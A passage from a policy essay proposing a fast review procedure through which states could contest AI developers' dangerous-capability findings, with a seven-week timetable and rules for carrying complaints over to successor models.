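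OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If Kenya had filed a complaint about the September model on the day of its release, OpenAI's reply would have been due on 2 October and the recommendation on 2 November. The two sides would still have been deciding whether to try mediation when the November model came out. The investigation would have ended in June 2027, and OpenAI's response would have arrived in late July. If OpenAI kept releasing models at the same pace, it would have released four models newer than the September one by then.

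The World Bank enforces its two 21-day limits strictly and excuses only delays beyond the parties' control. These limits suit a road or a dam, which will still be there after a year, but the timetable would be too slow for AI even if everyone kept to it.

### A seven-week calendar

An AI procedure could save much of this time because the evidence is mostly in files that the developer already has. It could run as follows:

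| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Developer hands over the trial records and its reply | 1 week |
| Reviewers decide whether to take the case | 1 week |
| Reviewers check the records and repeat selected tests | 4 weeks |
| Both sides comment, and the reviewers decide | 1 week |

If Kenya took three weeks to prepare its complaint, the reviewers would decide 70 days after the release. At the pace of OpenAI's autumn releases, the next model would come out five days later.

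This calendar is too short for new trials with people. Reviewers can rerun a computer test in days, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that studies of what novices can do may take months to plan and run. The pilot asked staff with no laboratory experience to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and get them to produce a protein fragment. Written plans are quicker to test than laboratory work, but the developer would still have to recruit 696 people and find experts to grade their plans.

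In seven weeks, the reviewers could decide whether the existing evidence supports the finding, but they could not measure the true ratio. Such a decision would be enough for Kenya's complaint, which can be resolved with arithmetic alone. It would be less useful to a state that suspected the developer had recruited unusually slow novices, because testing this might require a new group of people. In that case, the reviewers could rule on the records after seven weeks and leave the safeguards in place while the developer ran a larger trial.

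Outsiders have already done part of this work without access to private records. *Review of the CB risk determination* examines Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, but noted that the finding depended on the judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the chemical risk. They also estimated that the people the model was compared with on one biological design test had two to ten times its resources, so the model may have been capable of more. They could not settle this from public evidence, but official reviewers could ask Anthropic to rerun the test with a larger budget for the model.

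The short calendar also drops mediation and gives both sides less time to correct mistakes. A developer with a large legal department can answer in a week more easily than a small government can comment on that answer. The procedure's secretariat would have to supply a statistician to any state that lacked one, or the short calendar would mainly help the developer.

### Whether the complaint should carry over to the next model

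Even a seven-week procedure will sometimes finish after the next model is released. An order against one model should cover later ones, and a similar rule should apply to complaints that are still undecided.

Developers already use their findings about one model to assess another. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. For models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic may leave out uplift trials. Reusing findings is a sensible way to save effort, but a mistake in the first finding affects all the later ones that rely on it. When Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was below its threshold for novel weapons, it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier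 models. If a state had overturned that finding, the comparison with Mythos 5 would no longer have shown that Opus 5 was below the threshold.

If a developer can reuse a finding, a complaint about it should carry over too. Kenya's complaint should automatically cover any later model that the developer clears by relying on the disputed trial or on a comparison with the disputed model. It should also cover a direct successor unless the developer has new evidence, since successors are usually at least as capable. According to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Lower cost also matters, because an attacker could afford more attempts.

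A lower score for the new model should not be enough to clear the developer. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one virology test where Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic did not think the newer model was less capable, because it had given shorter answers that left out steps the graders rewarded. Trials with people can also mislead. In Anthropic's virology trials, people using Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical mistakes, while those using the older Opus 4.5 made 5.6. Both groups had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over only three, which may explain some of the difference.

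Vaccaro and colleagues propose a cheaper way to assess successor models. Researchers would use past trials to learn how scores on public tests relate to how much a model helps people, then use new versions' scores to estimate how much each one helps. They would run a new trial with people only as a spot check or when the estimate crossed a set level. This could show which successors need attention first. But if the past trials were as imprecise as the invented one, the estimates would be imprecise too, and a developer should not be able to end a complaint with an estimate alone.

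Carrying complaints over could also be unfair to developers, who might face the same accusation with every release. A developer should be able to end the complaint against a new model by running a trial large enough to rule out a doubling. Rejections should carry over too. The World Bank does not let people repeat a request on which the Panel has already made a recommendation, unless they have new evidence or circumstances have changed. Under a similar rule, a new version alone would not let Kenya repeat a complaint it had lost. Kenya could file again if the new model did clearly better on the disputed task, or if the developer had given the model tools that the novices in the original trial did not have.
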